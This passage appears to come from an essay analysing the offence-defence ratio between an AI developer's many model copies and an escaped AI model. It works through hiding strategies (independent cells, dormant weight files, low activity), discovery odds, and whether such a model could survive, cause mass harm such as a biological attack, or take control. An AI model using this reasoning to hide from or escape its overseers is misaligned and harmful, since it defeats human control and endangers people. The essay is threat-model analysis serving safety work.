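Barak was unsure that intelligence is what limits either attack or defence. If it isn't, the number of copies on each side may not matter much. Thousands of copies might design a vaccine in days and then wait months for people to test and manufacture it. An escaped model would have similar difficulties, since it has no laboratory and would need people to work for it, knowingly or not.

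This gives defenders a chance to act before anyone needs treatment. The reader accepted that American intelligence agencies might find it fairly easy to stop the project under discussion if they tried. Checking orders for dangerous materials and watching for suspicious laboratory work probably take far fewer defenders per attacker than protecting billions of people from a disease that is already spreading. The developer's copies could help check orders and laboratory work, but only if governments and suppliers gave them the records.

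The balance may also change with technology. The reader expected the ratio to be worst during some intermediate period and thought defence might not be at much of a disadvantage in the long run. But some defences might be very unpleasant, such as having everyone live in sealed buildings. Another reader pointed out that countries spent far more on fighting Covid-19 than creating such a pandemic would cost. On that measure *k* is already high, even for a disease most people survive.

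### Hiding and removal

When the escaped model is only trying to stay hidden, the number of defenders needed depends mainly on how many places they have to search. Suppose it could be on any of ten million machines and each defending copy can check 1,000. The developer needs 10,000 defenders whether there is one escaped copy or ten, so *k* is 10,000 for one copy and 1,000 for ten. A smaller escaped group has a higher *k*, whereas under either of Lanchester's laws *k* depends only on the relative quality of the two sides' copies.

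METR and others who think removal would be impractical usually picture separate cells, each able to continue if the others disappear. The arithmetic supports this if the cells are truly separate. If there are 20 and defenders have a 95% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding them all is:

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

With 100 cells it falls to 0.6%. A cell can also leave behind a stored file of weights, which uses no processor time and sends no messages, but the model stays dormant until someone or something loads the file onto suitable hardware.

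The opposing view is that anything an escaped model does to become more powerful makes it easier to find. It needs money to rent chips, and payments leave records. If it steals computing time, the owners may notice their machines slowing down. Its electricity use could also reveal it, since a single GB200 rack uses roughly as much as 100 American homes, and a hundred racks use as much as a small town.

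Training a strong successor would expose the model even more. A large training run needs many chips exchanging data quickly for weeks or months, so the model would have to put them in one place or send huge amounts of data between cells. Spreading twenty cells across twenty countries makes them harder to find but poorly suited to this work. Stealing a better model from a developer would avoid the training but require another break-in at one of the best-guarded sites there are.

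The two views are compatible because they concern different levels of activity. The next table starts with 20 independent cells and assumes they don't create new ones. The monthly risks are illustrative.

| Chance of discovery per month | Chance that a given cell lasts a year | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, for a cell that does very little | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 20%, for a cell that earns and spends | 7% | 76% |
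| 40%, for a cell that is growing fast | 0.2% | 4% |

Cells that do very little are almost certain to outlast the search, while cells that grow fast will probably all be gone within a year. Between these extremes, most cells disappear but the group often survives. The group would do better if its cells started new ones. With a 20% chance of being lost each month, each cell would need to start a new one about every five months to keep the numbers steady, but every new cell requires another purchase or break-in that somebody might notice.

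The cells may be less independent than assumed in the table. They have the same weights, so they may choose similar hiding places, use similar false identities or make the same mistake with payments. Searchers who find one cell could learn how to find the others. The developer can also ask its own copies where they would hide, if it can trust their answers.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak distinguishes locks from alarms. An attacker can fail many times against a lock and needs to succeed only once, but has to avoid an alarm every time. Barak is writing about people who misuse AI through a developer's service, though the distinction also applies to an escaped model. The model has the attacker's usual advantage when it looks for a way into a network, and loses it when it has to keep earning money and moving data without attracting attention.

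A developer with many copies still can't search machines whose owners refuse access, and cloud companies have reason to refuse because some of their customers pay for privacy. Those companies could do much of the search themselves, since they know who rents large numbers of chips. They are much less likely to find a small model running on somebody's home computer.

### How the answer depends on the aim

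An escaped model that wants to survive has a much easier task than one that wants to rule the world, so *k* can't be the same for both. When *k* is Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio-for-success, it falls as the attacker's goal gets harder, because the attacker needs more copies while the number of defenders stays the same. In the program with 1,000 flaws, of which the defenders have fixed 900, *k* is 90 if the attacker needs one zero day, 9 if it needs ten and 0.9 if it needs a hundred.

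| Aim of the escaped model | What defenders have to do | Likely *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | Find every running copy and every stored file | Very high, especially if the model does little |
| Cause great harm | Protect all the likely targets, or stop the attack early | From about 1 for thoroughly repaired software to perhaps well over 100 in biology |
| Take control | Stop it gaining more power than everyone else | Low if it has to win many open contests; as high as for great harm if one attack is enough |

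A 10,000 to 1 lead would probably not let the developer eliminate an escaped model that stayed small, but it ought to be more than enough to stop one that tried to take control by building companies, buying data centres and winning a long series of conflicts. Each step would make the model more visible and bring it up against opponents with far more compute.

Barak and his reader disagree most about whether an escaped model could skip those steps. If a single biological attack could leave it stronger than all the survivors, the *k* that matters for control is the one for mass killing, and a lead of 100 to 1 may be too small. If no such attack exists, or governments can reliably stop it at the laboratory, an escaped model has to go through those slow steps, and its small numbers are a serious disadvantage.

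The longer a hidden model survives, the more chances it has to cause great harm. If, for example, it has a 2% chance each year of finding and using a way to do so, the chance over ten years is about 18%. Even if the developer never finds the last copy, it can reduce the yearly risk by repairing software and helping to improve defences against disease.
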